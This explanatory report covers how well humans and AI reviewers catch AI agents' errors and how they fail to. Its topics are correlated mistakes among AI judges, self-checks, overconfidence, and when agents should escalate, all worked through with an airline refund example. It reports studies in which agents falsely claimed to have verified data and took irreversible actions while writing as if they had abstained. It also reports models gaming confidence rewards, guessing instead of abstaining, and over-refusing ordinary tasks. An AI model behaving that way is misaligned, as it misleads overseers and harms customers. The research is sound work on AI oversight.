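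For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Its work became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, its explanations were unconvincing, so evaluators often chose "unsure". Approval was therefore a poor guide to accuracy in both versions. The experiment is from 2024 and does not measure how persuasive current agents' errors are. An agent has less to gain from persuading people if its reward depends on a program that checks the end state.

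### What helps reviewers

Biro's doctors and Dratsch's radiologists missed most of the errors, even though they were experts doing familiar work. Experts might still do much better than these experiments suggest if they had enough time, good tools and a reason for doubt. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support for this. It found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks that fit their work, while five of the other nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the task.

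Programming skill affects how many errors people catch. In Dissanayake's experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent bugs, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. A company that assigns reviews to junior staff because the agent now does the difficult work may therefore lower its catch rate.

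The evidence that taking more time helps is weaker. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the bug and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve people's search for rare targets. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. The only method that worked was to mix in short bursts of frequent targets and tell people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms.

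People also seem to catch more errors in code when they have a reason to doubt it. Halfway through Dissanayake's experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent bugs before this feedback and 51% after it. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the bug, and participants more often recognized it. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. An employer could give reviewers similar feedback by planting known errors in an agent's work and telling them which ones they missed. This would also help the employer measure their catch rate.

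General warnings are probably less effective, since 20 hours of training did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that this duty had been postponed to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

A company can also have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. But some over-reliance remains. The physicians in Chanda's study answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the system contradicted. The company also loses much of the time it hoped to save, because a person still does every task.

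Explanations have mixed effects. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, plain-language comments on the assertions did not help overall, and inaccurate or incomplete comments made programmers more confident than having no comment did.

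Human review can work much better than it did in these experiments. *For the record*, a review of AI tools for medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. Reviewers have good reason to look for errors that common. If the airline's clerks did as well, the refund agent would need to be only 74% accurate to break even. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

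People can also catch errors that agents overlook. In the X-ray experiments, the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person judged from plots whether the results made physical sense.

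## Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

AI reviewers catch some errors that people miss, at least in software. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on code changes with bugs that people had found only after accepting the change. The best reviewer pointed out 64% of these bugs. An AI reviewer raises a deployment's catch rate less if it misses the same errors as the existing checks.

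The airline could have its refund agent's own model recheck each answer, have a second model review it, or have several models handle the same request separately and use a program to compare their results. Rechecking takes only one more question to the same model, but that model may repeat its mistake.

### When a model rechecks its own answer

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) gave five small models (1.1 to 8 billion parameters) multiple-choice questions, then asked each whether its answer was correct. Phalod used the probability the model assigned to "True" as its confidence. The models could skip the questions they were least confident about, and Phalod measured the error rate on the share they still answered, called coverage.

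Phalod compared this self-check with two scores that come free with the answer. One averages the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the pieces of text in the answer, and the other adds them up. The strongest self-checker, Qwen-7B, had these error rates:

| Questions | Coverage | Average score | Self-check | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (difficult science) | 80% | 36.9% | 27.1% | 23.5% |
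| ARC-Challenge | 50% | 36.2% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 80% | 44.4% | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 50% | 39.2% | 35.1% | 25.7% |

The self-check helped a lot on the science questions but only a little on the misconceptions. The summed score needed no second pass and did better in three of the four rows, but it also selected its own answers, which may have been more accurate. On TruthfulQA, the smallest model's self-check gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 36% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

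One possible explanation is that a second look can expose a slip in reasoning, while a model that has learned a misconception will probably approve it again. Phalod interprets the results similarly but did not test this explanation, and the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

Larger models do not necessarily gain more from rechecking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model from a different family, and more accurate models did not gain more from self-checks. Qwen3 models already included phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, so there may have been few errors left for another check to catch.

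Self-checks may also be biased. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The models did not know which model had written each answer, and the comparison accounted for some models' errors being more convincing than others'.

A second model only helps if it is capable enough to find the errors, though. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models check solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three reviewers, could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions. A company that pairs an expensive agent with a cheap reviewer could have the same problem.

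### When two reviewers miss the same errors

Suppose the airline uses two AI reviewers that each miss 20% of errors. The share of errors that gets past both is 20% times the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses. The table shows how this affects the accuracy the refund agent needs, excluding the cost of the reviews.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Errors missed by both | Accuracy needed to break even | Accuracy needed for a 0.1% limit on silent errors |
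|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent misses) | 4% | 56% | 97.5% |
| 60% | 12% | 74% | 99.2% |
| 100% (identical misses) | 20% | 81% | 99.5% |

A second approval can look like confirmation even when it adds little. Suppose 5% of refunds are wrong and neither reviewer ever rejects a correct one. A refund approved by one reviewer has a 1.0% chance of being wrong. A second approval lowers that to 0.2% if the reviewers' misses are independent and to 0.6% in the middle case. If both reviewers miss the same errors, it stays at 1.0%.

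### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models share more errors than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

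The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that a second model misses an error. The figure matters most when a company has two models do the same task and compares their answers, because the comparison can't reveal an error if both models give the same wrong answer.

Similarity also affects how one model grades another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found, as Kim's group did, that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became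 more capable.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. So when one was wrong, another was also wrong roughly 60% of the time, as in the middle row of the table above.

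Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges built on small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. If the correlation, ρ, stays the same, adding judges cannot raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/ρ.

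Mixing strong and weak judges made the panel more independent but did not always make it more accurate. A panel of six leading models and five open-weight ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on one dataset, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second dataset about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

Even a unanimous panel of AI models can be wrong fairly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

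In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Different kinds of AI tools can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and specialized "decision models" score work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, though disagreement among the human raters may explain some of them.

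### Does a second model find different errors?

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured how often two AI reviewers miss the same errors, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A new Claude session found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both missed 65, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors, but 69% of those that Claude missed.

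A Claude review paired with a GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the planted errors, or 57%, while two Claude reviews found 64, or 43%. This may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% on nearly the same material, and the mixed pair's lead over them was too small to rule out chance. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and Song did not check the matches by hand. Roughly 70% of the comments matched no planted error, although some may have identified real faults that were already there.

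Having several agents redo a task can work well even when their errors overlap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defense program to see whether their programs would fail on the same inputs. In the new experiment, coding agents wrote 48 versions that passed an initial screen of 200 tests, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs.

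Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Still, taking the majority result from three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. But if the airline's refund policy is ambiguous, several agents could misread it the same way and approve the wrong refund.

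### From CriticGPT to current code reviewers

AI review has its longest record in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on code from ChatGPT. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and trained CriticGPT partly on how well its comments identified them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

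CriticGPT also raised more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more false ones, so developers had to choose a balance. The code samples were short, and CriticGPT had trained on bugs planted the same way as those in the test, which may have given it an advantage over the contractors.

Current AI reviewers can search a whole project. Yang and colleagues assembled 1,000 open-source tasks, including bugs that human reviewers caught before accepting a change and bugs that people found later. An AI reviewer gets credit if one of its five most serious comments identifies the bug. Between February and July 2026, the best score rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

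This score doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that finds the bug and makes four mistaken comments gets full credit. The benchmark also includes only bugs that people eventually found, and AI reviewers may do worse on bugs that people missed. On code from one large company's private projects, scores dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because finding more of the bugs there required knowledge of the rest of the project.

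Other reviewers did much worse in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which uses 174 known defects from Python projects. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of them. Both models are older than Opus 5, and the simpler of the two setups was a single request to review the changed lines. Having a model critique and revise its own review helped every model tested, and raised GPT-5-mini's detection rate by 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on which AI judge scored it.

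Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful. Suggestions about style counted as useful, so a team that tracks only whether developers like the comments could greatly overestimate the share of defects the tool catches. Pereira and colleagues recommend testing a reviewer on known defects before relying on it, and using it to assist human reviewers rather than to decide which changes to accept.

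### Pairing AI reviewers with people

In the CriticGPT experiment, contractors who edited the critic's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but made fewer false claims, so the main benefit of adding a person was to remove false alarms.

Later evidence is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. They also cite a study of 4,335 code changes at a company, where developers acted on many AI comments but took longer on average to finish a change. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar Sweden in which developers generally preferred reviews that the AI began, but this preference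 doesn't show how many bugs they caught.

An AI reviewer can help a lot if people act on its correct warnings. Suppose the airline's clerks catch half of the refund agent's errors, and an AI reviewer catches 64% of the rest, as Opus 5 did with bugs that people had missed. Together they catch 82% of errors, so the agent breaks even at 80% accuracy instead of 91%, before counting the cost of the reviewer. If the clerks dismiss half of the reviewer's correct warnings, the combined catch rate is only 66%.

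### What makes an AI reviewer useful

A reviewer is more useful if it looks at evidence that other reviewers don't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected scientists' opinions of AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Several scientists noted that the AI had opened the authors' code, and one said that a human reviewer would not have done so. That scientist added that if the AI had read the code correctly, the paper's core data were basically wrong. These individual comments don't show how often such reviews are right.

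For the airline, the most useful evidence is usually the end state, which a reviewer could check by querying the payment system. The AI judges that did little better than guessing at spotting false success had only the transcript. The reviewer should have read-only access to the records so that it can't introduce errors of its own.

It also helps if the reviewer uses a different method from the agent. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more on mathematical and logical problems than on factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. An airline reviewer could calculate the refund from the fare and the cancellation fee before reading the agent's explanation. Code reviewers could run the code, but in Yang and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 did so in fewer than 10% of its steps. Some reviewers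 instead relied on misleading descriptions of the change.

An AI reviewer must not raise too many false alarms, and the tolerable number depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of refund errors and flags 10% of correct refunds. If the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, 1,000 refunds produce 35 correct flags and 95 false ones. If it gets 1% wrong, they produce 7 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only about one flag in fifteen is correct.

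At $5 per false alarm, the 99 false flags cost $495, while catching 7 errors saves $1,365. The reviewer is still worth having if clerks investigate every flag properly. But clerks who find nothing wrong fourteen times out of fifteen may begin to dismiss flags without looking carefully. If they dismissed two-thirds of the real errors, the savings would fall to $455, less than the $495 cost of the false alarms.

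## When should an agent hand a case to a person?

Checking an agent's work is one way to limit the harm from its errors. The agent can also abstain, which means not answering or acting on a case. An abstention that passes the case to a person is an escalation. Escalating takes that person's time, so it makes sense only when the agent is likely enough to get the case wrong.

### The limit for a single request

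The earlier comparison between an agent and a clerk also works for one request at a time. Let *p* be the agent's chance of getting that request wrong, and let *h* be what it costs a person to handle it correctly. Handing it over is worth *V* − *h*. Letting the agent act is worth *V* − *p* × (*V* + *L*) on average, where *L* is the average loss per error, as before. The agent should therefore act only when:

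*p* < *h* / (*V* + *L*)

At the airline, a correct refund is worth $10 and the clerk's net gain is $4, so *h* is $6. If staff catch every error, each one costs $5 and the limit is 6/15, or 40%; if they catch none, each one costs $200 and the limit is 6/210, or about 3%.

Applying the limit to each request is worth more than applying it to the agent's average error rate. Suppose the agent gets 5% of requests wrong and nobody catches the errors. That rate is over the limit, so an airline that had to treat all requests alike would give them all to clerks and gain $4 on each. But suppose nine in ten requests are simple, and the agent has a 1% chance of getting each of those wrong and a 41% chance on each of the others. If the agent handles the simple requests and clerks handle the rest, the airline gains an average of $7.51 per request.

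The formula assumes the clerk makes no mistakes. If the clerk gets 2% of these requests wrong, and those errors have the same consequences as the agent's, the agent's limit rises by two percentage points, from about 3% to 5%.

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives this kind of rule for pattern-recognition machines, such as those that read printed characters. The machine rejects an input when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds a threshold. The threshold is how much more a rejection costs than a correct answer, divided by how much more an error costs than a correct answer. For the airline, that is again $6 divided by $210. No other rule gives fewer errors for the same share of rejections if the machine uses the true probabilities, but an agent has only estimates of them.

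### Asking, pausing, handing over and refusing

Handing a request over is one of four alternatives to acting alone. Another is to ask the customer a question, which works well when a single missing fact causes most of the risk. If a customer with two bookings doesn't say which one to refund, a guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. A question that lowers this to 1% saves about $103 when nobody catches errors.

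When the agent pauses for approval, it prepares the refund and a clerk accepts or rejects it. This takes less time than handling the request from the start, but the clerk may miss an error. Refusing leaves the task undone and earns nothing, so it is the right choice only if the airline should not do the task at all, or if a person would cost more than the $10 the task is worth.

Suppose approval costs $2 and the clerk catches 90% of errors. The agent should then act alone if its chance of error is below 1.1%, pause for approval between 1.1% and 11.6%, and hand the request over above that. If the clerk catches only 40% of errors, about the share of planted bugs the programmers found, approval is the best choice only when the agent's chance of error is between 2.6% and 3.0%, so an approval step with a weak reviewer is almost never worthwhile at these costs.

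### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, including SWE-bench, where an admitted failure scores the same as a broken patch. Developers who train models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

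OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but it falls behind if the scoring deducts even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer.

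Kalai's group proposes that tests state a confidence target, *t*, in their instructions. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. On average, a model with confidence *c* gains *c* points from being right and loses (1 − *c*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) from being wrong, so answering raises its expected score only if *c* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, both OpenAI models would score below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

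This is the airline's rule in different units. Compared with handing a request over, a correct refund gains $6 and an uncaught error loses $204, or 34 times as much, so the penalty is 34 points and the target is about 97%. If staff catch every error, the penalty falls to 1.5 points and the target to 60%.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai's group names two causes of false answers, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but does not separate them empirically. If missing knowledge is the bigger cause, new scoring rules will mainly produce more abstentions. That would still help the airline, because an abstention costs it $6 and an uncaught error costs far more.

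The right confidence target also varies between deployments. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that training with a fixed penalty gives a model a single tolerance for risk. A model trained for the airline that catches every error would act far too often at the airline that catches none. Stating the target in the prompt should solve this, but the paper cites an earlier attempt in which models trained that way did not learn to adjust their behavior to the target. It proposes a training method meant to fix that failure.

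Rewarding a model for honest confidence can also make it less accurate. If a developer rewards only the match between confidence and outcome, a model can earn the full reward by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed rewards led models to game the confidence score, which reduced accuracy mainly on harder questions.

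### Estimating the chance of error

The simplest way to estimate *p* is to ask the agent how confident it is. A developer can also use the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of its text, although providers of closed models often don't reveal them. A third method is to run the agent several times and see how often the results agree. This multiplies the cost and misses errors that every run repeats. It is also impractical for a real payment unless the agent can stop before paying.

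External signals don't depend on the model's assessment of its own work. They include a failed tool call, a refund above a set amount, and a database entry that contradicts the customer. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a method that breaks the record of a run into claims, estimates how well the evidence supports each one, and combines these estimates. On three benchmarks, the combined estimates were better calibrated than those from stated confidence, repeated sampling or token probabilities.

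Developers can also train a model to decide, before it starts, whether to attempt a question. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had small models choose between solving a question and delegating it to a stronger system. They scored the choices from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to questions the model could solve and questions it could not. Reinforcement learning raised one 4-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80. Checking whether five complete answers agreed scored 0.78, but the model had to generate all five first.

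The model kept all of its original performance in mathematics when it was trained with reinforcement learning, but only 13% when it was trained instead to copy the correct "solve" or "delegate" labels.

### Confidence before, during and after a task

Agents' stated confidence is usually too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began, several times during it, and after seeing the finished patch.

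| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate for the finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The models' estimates of their chance of success fell during the work, but they fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop didn't help identify which cases a person should take over. The models then regained confidence from the finished patches. In one case, an estimate rose from 45% before the work to 82% for a patch that looked sensible but failed.

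Calibration would let the airline compare an estimate with a limit such as 3%, but the estimates must also distinguish the cases that will fail from the rest. Calibration is easier to fix. Kaddour's group adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to match its actual success rates, which cut the average gap between the two from 42 percentage points to 1. But the estimates for finished patches were barely better than guessing at separating successes from failures (AUROC 0.58). After the adjustment, most cases would have an estimated chance of success near 35%, so an agent with a strict limit would hand nearly every case to a person.

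Asking the second copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, also brought the estimates closer to reality. This lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence about equally in good and bad patches. The other two models' confidence seemed to fall more in bad patches, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Searching for bugs raised the cost of each estimate from $0.23 to $0.52.

Estimates made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards (AUROC of 0.53 to 0.64, against 0.51 to 0.58), though this difference could also be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before starting averaged 99%. With a limit of 3%, it would have attempted most of the tasks, and it failed 78% of them.

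Models may apply the hand-over rule reasonably well and still make poor decisions because their estimates are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could solve about half the tasks. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and roughly broke even.

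In another of Barkan's experiments, the working agent estimated its chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell in Kaddour's study. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Kaddour's used a separate copy of the model as an observer. So a company can't assume an agent's confidence will drift in a particular direction during a task.

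Results are more encouraging for research questions, at least at the end of a task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models search the web for answers and state their confidence at every step. The confidence stated at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. It outperformed token probabilities and usually outperformed agreement between eight runs. Halfway through a task, no signal had an AUROC above 0.60.

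One reason is that the agents abandoned a line of search an average of 8.5 times per run on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Their earlier confidence therefore often referred to a search they had since dropped. The better result at the end may reflect the type of task. A researcher who finds a person matching every clue in a question has good evidence of being right, while a software patch can look correct and still fail.

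Training can improve the early estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for stating, at each step, a confidence that matched the task's final outcome. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12. The agent learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it remained poor at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognizing difficult tasks is the more useful skill for escalation, because a clerk can then take the case before the agent has changed anything.

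### Do agents stop when they should?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents decide whether to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should act in one version of each task, but the other version contains a single change that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

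The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, got about 59% of the pairs right, and the average was 46%. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks where they should act and abstained correctly in 59% of those where they should not. Newer models may do better. The results varied widely between the eight categories:

| Reason to abstain | Example | Average share of pairs right |
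|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Contradictory instructions | No flight can meet all the rebooking requirements | 33% |
| High stakes without confirmation | A transfer of $5 million from a personal account | 36% |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| Missing detail | A request to send a patient's record without naming the patient | 51% |
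| Risk discovered during the task | Files in a temporary folder carry a "do not delete" label | 56% |
| Failure of a necessary tool | The third step of four always returns an error | 56% |
| No suitable tool | A request for a Slack message when the agent has only email | 67% |

Agents did best when a tool was missing or broken, which is hard to overlook. To notice conflicting evidence, they have to compare two sources that each look fine. In one task, location data placed a pedestrian at two points about 7 kilometers apart within ten minutes. None of the models whose runs the researchers examined noticed the problem, and some reported that they had verified the data.

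The weak results for high-stakes actions matter because the limit on *p* should shrink as the loss from an error grows. The agents did not seem to adjust for this. When they should have abstained, they did so in their final messages about as often in tasks that would change records (63%) as in tasks that only required a report (62%). In the $5 million task, three models attempted the transfer and failed only because the account held less than $5,000. A company should therefore set its own limits for each type of action instead of relying on the agent to be more careful with larger sums.

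Skill at acting did not carry over to skill at abstaining. Across all combinations of model and category, the correlation between the two was −0.25, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Part of this weak correlation could come from differences in how readily models act, which help on one version of a task and hurt on the other. But the result doesn't support the hope that a more capable agent will also stop when it should.

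Telling an agent to be careful can improve or worsen its decisions about when to stop. A strict warning in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's share of correct pairs from 40% to 63%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 59% to 51%, because Opus was already cautious and now stopped in many cases it should have handled. An airline that adds such a warning should test it on ordinary refunds as well as suspicious ones.

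### When an abstention comes too late

Handing over a case is worth *V* − *h* only if the clerk can still do the task. In one *AgentAbstain* task, a user asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models canceled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. By then the passenger had no seat, and a clerk who took over might be unable to get the old one back. The airline would still have to pay for the error, even though the warning made it visible.

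Liu and colleagues call it "post-hoc abstention" when an agent takes the critical action and then writes as if it had held back. This happened in 2.6% of the runs where agents should have abstained. The rate was about 10% for GPT-5.1 on tasks that changed records. In another 18% of runs, the agent held back but did not say so. That does no immediate damage, but a customer waiting for a refund is still left waiting if nobody knows that the agent stopped.

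In the three categories where the reason to abstain appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the warning sign. Only 3% came from acting before the sign could have appeared. In most of these cases, the necessary evidence would have been available for a check just before the critical action.

*p* should therefore be compared with the limit just before the first step that the agent cannot undo. By then, the agent should have finished every lookup that could change the decision. Where possible, the irreversible step should also come last, since agents' confidence tends to be most informative once they have settled on an answer. For the rebooking, the agent would find and reserve the new seat before canceling the old one. If no seat met the requirements, the passenger would still have a flight when the clerk took over.

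## How many escalations does a lower error rate cost?

A company can lower an agent's error rate by escalating more cases, starting with those the agent seems most likely to get wrong. How many escalations this takes depends on how well the risk estimates distinguish cases the agent will get wrong from those it will get right.

### Escalating the riskiest cases

Suppose the airline's agent would get 100 of 1,000 refund requests wrong, and clerks can handle 300 of them. If the airline picks those 300 at random, they will contain about 30 of the errors. The agent then makes about 70 errors in the 700 cases it completes, so its selective risk (the error rate among the cases it completes itself) stays at about 10%. If the airline instead escalates the 300 requests with the highest estimated risk, and these include 70 of the errors, the selective risk falls to 30 in 700, or 4.3%. With a perfect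 ranking, escalating 100 requests would remove every error.

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage, which is the share of cases the agent completes. The table lists points on one curve that passes through the 4.3% case. The last column adds the clerks' errors, assuming they get 2% of escalated cases wrong.

| Cases escalated | Coverage | Agent's remaining errors | Selective risk | Error rate of agent and clerks together |
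|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 90% | 60 | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 300 | 70% | 30 | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | none | 2.0% |

The first 100 escalations remove 40 of the agent's errors, the next 100 remove 20 and the next 100 remove 10. By the single-case rule, an airline with these clerks and no other checks should escalate any request with more than about a 5% chance of error. The third hundred requests, at 10%, are above that threshold, but the remaining 700 are on average below it.

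Even a perfect ranking requires some escalations. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that an agent must hand over to reach a target:

minimum escalated share = (error rate without escalation − target) / (1 − target)

To get from 10% to 4.3%, the airline must escalate at least 60 of the 1,000 requests. The example has another 240 escalations because the ranking is imperfect. The minimum can be very high for a weak model. On one set of factual questions, the models Kotte tested were wrong 80% of the time, so they would have to decline at least 78% of the questions to reach a 10% error rate.

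### The errors people make

The last column of the table comes from this formula:

system error = coverage × selective risk + escalated share × human error

With 300 well-chosen escalations, the system error rate is 0.7 × 4.3% + 0.3 × 2%, or 3.6%. With 300 random ones, it is 7.6%. A perfect ranking gives 0.2%, which is twice the 0.1% limit on silent errors if nobody catches the clerks' mistakes. Escalating a case lowers the system error rate only if the clerk is less likely than the agent to get it wrong.

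A 2% human error rate is hard to achieve because the clerks receive the hardest cases. If they start from the agent's proposed refunds, they have to correct 64 of the 70 errors in those 300 cases, or 91%, without introducing any new ones. Reviewers in the four experiments with planted errors caught between 33% and 54% of them. If the clerks catch half, 35 errors remain and the system's error rate is 6.5% instead of 3.6%.

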